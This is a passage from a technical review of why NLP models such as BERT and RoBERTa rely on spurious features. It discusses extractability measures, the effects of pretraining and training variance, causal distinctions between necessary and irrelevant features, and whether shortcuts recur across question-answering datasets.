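Lovering and colleagues supplied such a measure for language models. It is based on a hypothetical sender and receiver who have the same list of sentences. The sender transmits, in blocks, whether each sentence contains a certain feature. After each block, both train a classifier on the answers so far and use it to predict the next block. The better the predictions, the fewer bits the sender needs for that block. The total number of bits is the *minimum description length*, or MDL. A feature has a small MDL if the classifier learns it accurately from few examples, and such a feature is called highly *extractable*.

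They compared a spurious feature s with a target feature t, which always determines the label, by taking the ratio

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

Above 1, the target feature is the easier one to extract. Below 1, the spurious feature is easier.

They also measured how much evidence the training data contains against the shortcut, using the share of examples that have the spurious feature but not the target feature, which they call the *s-only rate*. In a set of 2,000 examples, a rate of 1% means 20 sentences for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They hypothesised that the two numbers together predict reliance on the shortcut, because a model needs more of these examples to stop relying on it when the target feature is relatively hard to extract.

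The first support came from a small network that read sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples separated the two features. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network still made errors even when a large share of the training examples separated the two features.

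Lovering and colleagues then generated 20 datasets of English sentences, each pairing a grammatical rule with a spurious feature. In one, the model had to learn that "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is acceptable and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The spurious feature was a negation word, which both sentences contain. For each dataset, they found the lowest s-only rate at which a fine-tuned model became almost perfect. Across the 20 datasets, the rank correlation between this rate and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. A value of −1 would mean that a higher ratio always went with a lower rate. Where the target feature was clearly easier to extract, models ignored the spurious feature even if no training example separated the two.

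This is the best evidence for the view in language models, because a measurement made on each feature separately predicts what happens when the features compete. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause. Their classifier could also change all its parameters while they computed the MDL, much as a model does in fine-tuning, so the result is roughly that when several features are available, a model uses the ones it learns fastest in isolation. It doesn't explain what makes a feature fast to learn. The sentences also came from templates, and the target feature always predicted the label, whereas real datasets contain mislabelled and ambiguous examples.

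*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports this ratio for GPT-2 on a sentiment task and a toxicity task that share three pairs of features, which allows a small test of whether the order is stable across tasks. The ratios were 0.19, 0.57 and 5.64 for sentiment, and 0.29, 0.45 and 3.42 for toxicity, so the pairs fall in the same order. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since three pairs would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The ratios also describe only how easily the model can extract the features, so how much it relies on them would have to be compared separately.

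### How pretraining changes the preference

How easily a feature can be extracted depends on the model, so pretraining should change which features a model prefers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

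They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks, each of which paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In the training data for one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while no negative sentence had either. A model could label every training sentence correctly using either rule. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's labels showed which rule it had learned.

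Nearly all the models could learn each feature when it alone predicted the label, though models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two of the linguistic features poorly. When a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label, every model except RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface feature, and even RoBERTa-base often did. So a model may represent a linguistic feature well enough to use it and still not use it. Lovering's ratio offers an explanation, which is that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with its rival.

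Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these counterexamples to switch away from that rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of contradicting examples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
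| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

The trend is clear, but the last step may not be due only to the amount of text. RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used to train the other models.

All the surface features predicted the label perfectly, but the models used some much more than others. They made little use of sentence length, and most preferred the linguistic rule even when no examples contradicted the length rule. They strongly preferred capitalisation to the linguistic features, and had a weaker preference for word order and the presence of "the". The view implies a ranking of this kind. The ranking suggests, for example, that a model trained on SNLI would use the length of a hypothesis less than an equally predictive word. But one generator produced all the sentences, so the ranking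 might not hold in text that people wrote.

### Testing the prediction on other models

These results narrow the view's claim. If pretraining changes which features a model prefers, learning can't favour the same features in every model. The view still predicts that when two features are equally predictive in each of several datasets, a given pretrained model will prefer the same one in all of them.

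The condition about predictivity is necessary because, without it, the size of the dataset can change the order. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule costs

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper up to 2,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper after that. If both rules waste the same amount, N makes no difference and the simpler rule always wins. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on images of coloured digits moved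 between features in the sequence their theory predicts. They also point out that more data can do harm, since a very large dataset may justify learning a complicated cue that works only in the places where the data came from.

The order may also depend on the type of network. Paren trained two types on a deliberately hard feature, whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A longer string makes the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. Transformers, the type behind BERT and most later language models, did better with flipped labels but did poorly with long strings, even when the feature was perfectly predictive. Plain layered networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, which may explain some of the difference.

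Recent tests on language models give partial support. *UNMASK* (2026) reports experiments on MNLI in which both BERT and RoBERTa relied on three versions of word overlap in all three training runs, while three features linked to contradiction misled only BERT. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a remedy based on simplicity bias. The remedy uses a small model to identify examples that are learned slowly, then trains the main model on them more often. This lowered the main model's error on new text, which is consistent with easy features having crowded out harder ones, but extra training on difficult examples could help for other reasons.

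*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents, with the level of spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and the best method depended on the task. The exceptions could be due to features that were hard to extract, but extractability can't be inferred from the strength of a correlation. It is also hard to measure in models that learn from examples in a prompt, because, as *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes, it is difficult to define for them.

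### Identical training runs that disagree

If the data and the pretrained model determine which features are easy to extract, repeating the training should produce the same shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run used the same examples and pretrained parameters. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

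The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But their results on HANS varied widely, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches.

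This rules out a strict version of the view, in which models always rely on the easiest feature. A defender can reply that models only tend to prefer it, and the other results on HANS support that reply. The table gives accuracy on pairs where each overlap rule leads to the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50%.

| Rule that fails | Lowest run (%) | Average (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
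| The hypothesis uses only words from the premise | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of those words | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| The hypothesis is a complete phrase of the premise | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Results varied greatly only in the first of these categories, and even the best run in that category wrongly answered "entailment" on 45% of the pairs. So the runs differed in how strongly they favoured overlap, but nearly all of them favoured it.

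The variation may nevertheless be more than noise around a single preference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. It found that models that did relatively well on the first category and models that failed badly lie in separate regions of parameter space, with a barrier of higher error between them. On that account, a preference is the probability that a run ends up in one region or the other. The preference may also differ between types of network. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 100 runs of each of six types, in which some types always learned the same rule and the runs of other types split between two rules.

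A statistical preference is harder to test because one run per dataset is not enough. Accuracy in the first category had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. Even if two datasets produced the same preference, single runs on each would typically differ by about 17 points. With ten runs on each, the averages would typically differ by about 5 points. Larger models may need more runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the base and large versions of BERT on a paraphrase dataset. The error rate on ordinary test examples had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the base version and 2.24 points for the large one.

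## The view that spurious features differ in kind

The explanations based on data collection and on learning both treat spurious features as a single class. A third view is that the class contains two different kinds of feature, so we should not expect one mechanism to explain both.

Joshi and colleagues argue for this view with two examples. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would still be a favourable review if it named a different director, so a model should ignore the name. In the other example, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, but nobody could tell that if "not" were blanked out. A model should use "not", as long as it also uses the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues call features like the director's name *irrelevant* and features like "not" *necessary*, and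 argue that necessary ones are more common in language tasks.

Researchers rarely make this distinction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature and found that very few papers used a causal definition of "spurious". Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, wasn't something a person would use, or could do harm. Some formal definitions, including the one in the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), cover only irrelevant features.

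### Two sources of dependence

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first could change the second. The graph includes a common cause of all the words in a text, such as the writer of a review. Arrows run from this cause to each word, and from some of the words to the label.

A word can be correlated with the label because the two share a common cause, which statisticians call a *confounder*, or because the word itself affects the label. "Titanic" is an example of the first kind. Reviews of famous films tend to be favourable, so "Titanic" often appears near words like "great", which determine the label, but it has no effect of its own. "Not" does affect the label, because adding it to "It's good" changes the verdict.

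The correlation between "not" and the contradiction label in SNLI and MNLI comes partly from the language and partly from the crowd workers. "Not" affects whether two sentences conflict, and workers also tend to negate a premise when they need a contradiction. Counting the word can't separate these two sources.

To tell the kinds of feature apart, Joshi and colleagues use two quantities from the theory of causation. The *probability of necessity* applies to a text that contains feature x and has label y. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

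PN = P(label would not be y if x were replaced | x present, label is y, rest of the text)

The *probability of sufficiency* applies to a text that lacks x and has some other label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce y:

PS = P(label would be y if x were added | x absent, label is not y, rest of the text)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both vary from text to text. "Titanic" affects the label in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", and "not" can have no effect in a hypothesis that already contradicts its premise for another reason. Averaging over texts gives one PN and one PS for each pair of feature and label. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. An irrelevant feature has low PN and low PS, while a necessary one has high PN and low PS. Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition is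 strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any feature, and suggest that in practice a feature with high PS can count as non-spurious.

Their worked example is word overlap. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing one shared word can give "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" or "The actor paid the guard", all of which are neutral. "An actor paid the doctor" is still entailed, but a random replacement is unlikely to stay that close in meaning. Overlap therefore has high PN for entailment, but its PS is low because many hypotheses share all their words with the premise and still don't follow from it.

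Joshi and colleagues also estimated PN by experiment. In a random sample of 20 examples, they used RoBERTa-large to fill in a blank where the feature had been, then labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly different from 0.

A more serious problem is that PN depends on what replaces the feature. *UNMASK* describes a method in which a language model edits a feature out of a pair of sentences without changing the relation between them. For instance, "The shop is not open" could become "The shop is closed". If every replacement were like that, the PN of "not" would be zero. The choice Joshi and colleagues made is easy to defend for negation, because replacing "not" with another word usually does reverse the meaning. It is harder to defend for overlap,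 because replacing a shared word changes the meaning as well as the overlap, and the label depends on the meaning. A paraphrase of "The actor paid the doctor" that shared no words with the premise would still be entailed. Overlap is therefore a less convincing example of a necessary feature than negation is.

### Experiments on the two kinds

The distinction affects how to test a model. For an irrelevant feature, researchers can change the feature and check that the prediction stays the same. That test would be wrong for "not", because changing it should change the prediction. Researchers have to keep the feature and change the words around it, which introduces new constructions that the model may never have learned. Joshi and colleagues suggest that such constructions explain why RoBERTa-large did much worse on HANS than on MNLI's own high-overlap pairs.

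Their other experiments compare natural word overlap with exclamation marks they added to MNLI hypotheses. A quarter of the examples had the marks, and 90% of those were neutral.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether balancing labels is enough to make a model insensitive to a feature. They took MNLI examples with high overlap (the premise contains over 80% of the hypothesis's words) and low overlap (under 20%), made the three labels equally common in each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. They did the same for examples with and without "!!". Switching between the punctuation groups made little difference to performance. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in training. They suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may only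 require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers added the exclamation marks themselves. Examples with and without them were otherwise alike, whereas pairs with high and low overlap differ in many ways. An irrelevant feature that occurs naturally could behave more like overlap. Reviews that mention Spielberg, for example, probably discuss different films, in different words, from reviews that don't.

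A second experiment used iterative null-space projection to try to erase each feature from the model's internal representation of the text. This method trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, classifiers could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had fallen sharply. With negation, accuracy held up for much longer and then dropped suddenly. Erasing the punctuation did little harm. The representation has only 1,024 dimensions, so 300 rounds could have destroyed much besides overlap, but the punctuation result makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

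Joshi and colleagues attribute the damage to *composite features*. "Not" affects the label only in combination with other words, as in "not good", so deleting every trace of "not" also deletes the combination. Methods that separate good features from bad ones should have the same difficulty. For example, *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) describes a method that makes the features in a classifier's final layer more independent and then selects the causal ones. That could work for a director's name, but the classifier may not represent "not" as a separate feature that can be discarded.

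The third experiment measured how easily a classifier could extract each feature after *debiasing*, which is training designed to reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Its measure, compression, is based on the description length discussed earlier, and higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

| Training method | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
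| Subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss (DFL) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling deletes examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. Group DRO focuses training on the group of examples where the model performs worst. The last two methods use a second, deliberately biased model to reduce the influence of examples whose labels the spurious feature predicts correctly.

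Negation and overlap are at least as easy to extract after debiasing as before, which fits the idea that a model still needs them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the punctuation feature, by contrast, becomes harder to extract. This holds for subsampling and group DRO, but product of experts lowers its extractability by only a tenth and DFL doesn't lower it at all. The contrast between the two kinds of feature therefore depends on the debiasing method. Even after subsampling, "!!" remains much easier to extract than overlap, so high extractability alone is weak evidence that a feature is necessary.

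A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence, because it tests the same feature when it is irrelevant to the label and when it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers were identical, so the 2 was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reversed the label, which made it necessary. They then varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second, even with no correlation. Since the feature was the same, the difference must come from its role in the task. It is less clear whether this holds for large pretrained models, which can recognise "not" before they see any labels.

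### Invariance to a feature

For irrelevant features, there is a precise statement of what a good model should do. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model f *counterfactually invariant* to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A sentiment classifier that gives "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" different scores fails this condition.

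Nobody can observe both versions of most texts, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that can be checked in ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on the direction of causation. Shoppers read a review before they vote on whether it was helpful, so the text causes the label. In MNLI, workers knew the label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the label causes the text. When the text causes the label and the correlation comes from a confounder, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for every value of Z. When the label causes the text, the distribution need only be the same across values of Z among examples that share a label. Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty and added it to training.

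They tested the penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, with BERT predicting helpfulness and the sentiment of the review as Z. They arranged the training data so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful. Ordinary BERT learned this correlation and did worse than chance on data where it was reversed, with 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones counted as helpful. Accuracy held up much better on the altered data with the penalty that matched the direction of causation, but it fell somewhat on data like the training set.

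On MNLI, with negation as Z, they predicted that only the penalty applied within each label would help. That penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation while slightly lowering overall accuracy, and the other penalty brought no improvement. The result is compatible with the view of Joshi and colleagues that negation is a necessary feature and that a model should not be invariant to it, because the penalty that worked doesn't require invariance. A perfect classifier would satisfy it, since among true contradictions it would always answer "contradiction", with or without "not". The same classifier would violate the other penalty, because contradictions are more common among hypotheses with "not".

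Veitch and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, the best invariant model for one domain is also the best invariant model for another. The domains must also have the same causal structure and the same mix of labels, and differ only in the confounding or in which examples were selected. But a model that isn't invariant may do better. They show that the best invariant model has the best worst-case performance across such domains when the association is *purely spurious*, which roughly means that the part of the text affected by Z adds nothing useful once Z is known. When the association isn't purely spurious, an invariant model discards information that would help in every domain.

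Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, treat the difference between the two kinds as a matter of degree. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which helps when the text is ambiguous but can mislead when the text is clearly hostile. They propose estimating how much the label changes on average when the feature changes and the rest of the text stays the same, then training the model to respond by that amount. If the estimate is zero, this amounts to invariance. On film reviews and toxic comments, their method improved accuracy both overall and on examples that broke the correlation. Many real cues may fall between a director's name and "not", and a two-way classification would be too coarse for them.

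### Correlation without an effect, and an effect without correlation

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses an invented grammar to show that a feature's correlation with the label can differ completely from its effect on the label. Each sentence has a subject, a linking phrase that may be negated, and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the last two parts.

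Half of the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how often pizza is praised. A share (1 + α)/4 of all sentences praise pizza, and (1 − α)/4 criticise it. If α is 0.5, the shares are 37.5% and 12.5%, so three quarters of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict the label but has no effect on it, since replacing it with "sushi" in any of these sentences would leave the sentiment unchanged.

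Conversely, a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive sentences say that something "is delicious" and half that it "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". "Isn't" then appears equally often with each label and doesn't predict the label on its own, yet removing it always reverses the sentiment. By the standard behind competency problems, this dataset has no artifact in its negations or its adjectives. But such a balance is very unlikely to arise by accident, so some correlation is likely even when no annotator is biased.

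Eisenstein remarks that non-causal correlations often fail to transfer to other domains. For example, α would be negative in a population that prefers sushi. A correlation that comes from a word's meaning is safer, because it would mislead a model only if the word changed meaning. More generally, he says, how often people use an expression varies between settings, while basic facts about the language mostly stay the same.

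Eisenstein's analysis also exposes a gap in the causal account. Changing "was" to "was not" or "delicious" to "disappointing" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. The grammar does not explain why researchers worry about models that rely on "not" but accept models that rely on "delicious". Eisenstein suggests that comparing tasks might explain this difference, if people prefer each word to be directly informative about only a few labels.

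### A prediction about recurrence

The framework suggests that a necessary feature should correlate with the label in many datasets, because language itself links the two. An irrelevant feature's correlation depends on a confounder, so it should appear only where that confounder operates. This prediction is an inference from the framework, not a claim that Joshi and colleagues make.

Some familiar cases fit this view. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a 2022 talk by He He, one of Joshi's co-authors, lists word overlap as a misleading cue for whether one sentence entails another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and which sentence answers a question. By contrast, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) gives the example of the word "free", which a classifier associates with negative reviews because it is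 frequent in negative book reviews. There is no obvious reason to expect the word to be frequent in negative restaurant reviews.

Eisenstein's grammar shows why the prediction can't be quite right for necessary features. A word that affects the label produces a correlation only if people use it more with one label than another, and such habits vary. Earlier evidence is similarly mixed: negation and overlap predict the label in SICK, whose sentences came from rules, but negation doesn't stand out as a predictor in MPE or in the inference pairs made from questions about films.

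Length is a harder test of the other half of the prediction. People don't judge whether one sentence entails another by counting words, but Gururangan and colleagues found that long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral. If length is irrelevant to entailment, this correlation might seem peculiar to SNLI.

But its confounder is probably not peculiar to SNLI. Workers for both SNLI and MNLI had to write a sentence that might be true, and an easy way to do that is to add a detail the premise doesn't mention, which makes the sentence longer. The correlation is therefore likely to recur wherever workers get that request. Length may also be partly relevant to the label. "A man is outside" may follow from a premise when "A man is outside waiting for his sister" does not, so a random change that lengthens a hypothesis could well change its label. The extra information is what matters, and length is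 a rough sign of it. Either way, we can't predict that a feature's correlation will stay in one dataset just because the feature looks irrelevant.

Studies outside language suggest the same. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), compared models on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on subjects such as income, health and voting. In every task, models given all available features were more accurate in new domains than models given only causes of the outcome. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks. They found that many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome in every domain, while several features classed as causal had shifted most. The causal features may have been wrongly chosen or confounded. Still, Machlanski and colleagues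 point out that a non-causal correlation can be stable across all the domains in a study, even if it would fail elsewhere.

A more defensible prediction is that any correlation recurs where its source does. A necessary feature's correlation comes partly from the language, which all English datasets share, and partly from habits of use, which may differ between datasets. An irrelevant feature's correlation may come from a single website or from a widely used set of instructions. With this prediction, the view agrees with the data-collection view about length, and the two disagree mainly about negation and other necessary features in datasets built in different ways.

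The table compares the three views. Most of the entries are inferences, since few of the researchers who proposed these views were trying to explain transfer.

| | Shared data collection | Preferences in learning | Differences in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Cues recur where datasets share a protocol | No prediction, since the view is about what models use | Necessary features recur widely, and irrelevant ones recur where their confounder does |
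| Order of preference | Follows predictivity, so it changes with the dataset | Follows availability, so it is stable for a given model when predictivity is equal | No fixed order, but models should keep using necessary features after debiasing |
| Model components | No prediction | Shortcuts use whatever the model already extracts easily, whether or not they share it | Necessary features use components that the task also needs, while irrelevant ones can be separate |
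| Remedies | A better protocol weakens all the cues it produced | Counterexamples and more pretraining help, and easily extracted cues need more of both | Erasing or balancing works for irrelevant features, while necessary ones need more examples of rare combinations |

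## Whether datasets for the same task contain the same shortcuts

Question answering is useful for testing predictions about whether shortcuts recur, because researchers have built its datasets in very different ways. Workers wrote SQuAD's questions with the passage in front of them, while the questions in Natural Questions come from people searching Google. TriviaQA and SearchQA pair existing quiz questions with documents found afterwards. For NewsQA, workers wrote questions after seeing only the headline and summary of a news story. For AdversarialQA, workers tried to write questions that a model would get wrong.

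Researchers often train a model on SQuAD, test it on another question-answering dataset and treat a good score as evidence that it has learned the task. But if the two datasets share spurious features, the model could score well on both by using the same shortcut. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined whether this happens.

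### Reliance after training on different datasets

They studied five shortcuts that earlier research had found in question-answering models:

- **Question-word distance:** the answer is close to words from the question.
- **Keyword match:** the answer and the question have rare words in common.
- **Shared words:** the answer contains words from the question, rare or not.
- **Entity match:** the answer is the first name of the right type, such as the first person in the passage when the question begins with "Who".
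- **Answer length:** the answer has a certain number of words.

Reliance on a shortcut was measured as the relative drop in accuracy from the SQuAD validation examples that the shortcut solves to those it doesn't. A model that scored 90% on the first group and 81% on the second would have a relative drop of 10%.

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) computes a number for each example, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word, and splits the examples at the value that produces the largest accuracy gap between the two groups. To allow for chance, it repeatedly draws 800 examples from each group and subtracts a high estimate of accuracy on the harder group from a low estimate on the easier one. This makes the measured gap conservative, although choosing the split that maximises the gap tends to inflate it.

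Štefánik and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on each of the six datasets and measured its reliance on SQuAD's validation set every time.

| Training data | Average relative drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 |
| Natural Questions | 3.22 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 |

They conclude that the datasets contain the same types of shortcut, since a model can learn SQuAD's shortcuts without training on SQuAD. The differences among the first four datasets are too small to mean much, given how widely identical training runs can vary. The other two datasets differ more clearly from the rest, and both consist of quiz questions that were later matched with documents. That fits the view that data collection is responsible, but we can't tell from an average which shortcuts the two datasets encourage.

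Mikula and colleagues had earlier reported results for each feature separately, also using RoBERTa-large and SQuAD's validation set. The table gives the gap in percentage points for four training sets. The last column gives the smallest gap they found when comparing SQuAD's human annotators with one another.

| Feature | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
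| Answer length | 10.9 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 43.2 | 13.6 |
| Question-word distance | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Keyword match | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Entity match | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Position of the question's subject | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Position of the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Converting these gaps to relative drops and averaging over all seven features gives about 3.1 for SQuAD, 2.7 for AdversarialQA, 3.2 for Natural Questions and 14.6 for TriviaQA. The later averages are very close to these, so they probably cover seven features too, although the rest of that study uses five.

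Answer length accounts for about two thirds of TriviaQA's average. The model trained on TriviaQA got only 21.3% of the long-answer examples right, probably because quiz answers are usually short and its training data included few long ones. The relative measure also exaggerates the contrast, because the TriviaQA model is less accurate overall. The gaps for question-word distance are 4.8 points after training on SQuAD and 5.2 after training on TriviaQA, but the relative drops are 5.5% and 9.1%. Even so, the TriviaQA model's gap is larger than the SQuAD model's on every feature except answer position, where both are zero.

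### Harder examples and a single test set

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because the examples that the shortcut can't solve may be harder. Human accuracy helps check for this. People also do worse on long answers, where it is easy to disagree about where the answer ends, so most of the models' gaps on length are weak evidence of shortcuts. TriviaQA's gap of 43.2 points is too large to explain this way. On every feature other than length, the human gap is below one point.

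The best evidence of a shared shortcut is that all four models did worse when the answer was far from the question's words, while people did barely worse. The comparison with people isn't decisive, because an example can be hard for a model but easy for a person. A model may also lose more accuracy on hard examples than on easy ones when the data is unfamiliar, even if it hasn't learned any particular shortcut.

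Another limitation is that both studies used only SQuAD to measure reliance on shortcuts. The splits were the ones that produced the largest gaps for a SQuAD-trained model, so models trained on other datasets might show larger gaps with different splits. These tests also would not detect a shortcut found only in TriviaQA. They show that models trained on other datasets rely on the same shortcuts when tested on SQuAD. This suggests that those datasets contain the shortcuts too, but establishing this for TriviaQA would require counting how often the answer is near words from the question in its documents.

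The models might also have learned to rely on these features before fine-tuning, since all of them started from the same pretrained RoBERTa. Mikula and colleagues tested T0, a model trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, and found that it relied on these features even more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD did. But T0's training included other question-answering data, so this result doesn't show whether the reliance came from pretraining or from features that the datasets share.

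### Whether another dataset exposes reliance

Štefánik and colleagues also asked which datasets reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. They ranked ten SQuAD-trained models by accuracy on each dataset and by average reliance, then compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*. To calculate it, one takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

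τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models form 45 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by about 0.04.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Kendall's tau with the ranking by reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
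| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

A summary table elsewhere in the paper by Štefánik and colleagues gives tau as 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA. Recalculating it from the published ranks gives 0.81 and 0.76, so the figures above appear to be correct.

The gap between TriviaQA and SQuAD is only two or three pairs of models, which is weak evidence that TriviaQA exposes shortcuts better. With ten models, chance alone would often produce a tau of 0.25, so accuracy on SearchQA or Natural Questions is a poor guide to how much a model relies on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting, such as the markers between sections in SearchQA, causes the low values.

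A low tau is an unreliable sign that a dataset shares SQuAD's spurious features. Models that use these shortcuts should score well on a dataset that contains them, which would lower its tau. Yet training on TriviaQA produces heavy reliance on the shortcuts, and TriviaQA has the highest tau. Model size is a likely reason. The five large models all rank above the five smaller ones both on TriviaQA and on avoiding shortcuts, which alone puts 25 of the 45 model pairs in the same order. The two rankings agree much less among the large models.

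A higher score on another dataset does not show that a model relies less on shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues found that one debiasing method raised BERT's score on Natural Questions by 7.5 points but also made the model rely more on question-word distance.

### Detecting spurious words by comparing datasets

If spurious features were usually specific to one dataset, researchers could find them by comparing datasets. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) built a detection method on that assumption and applied it mainly to reviews.

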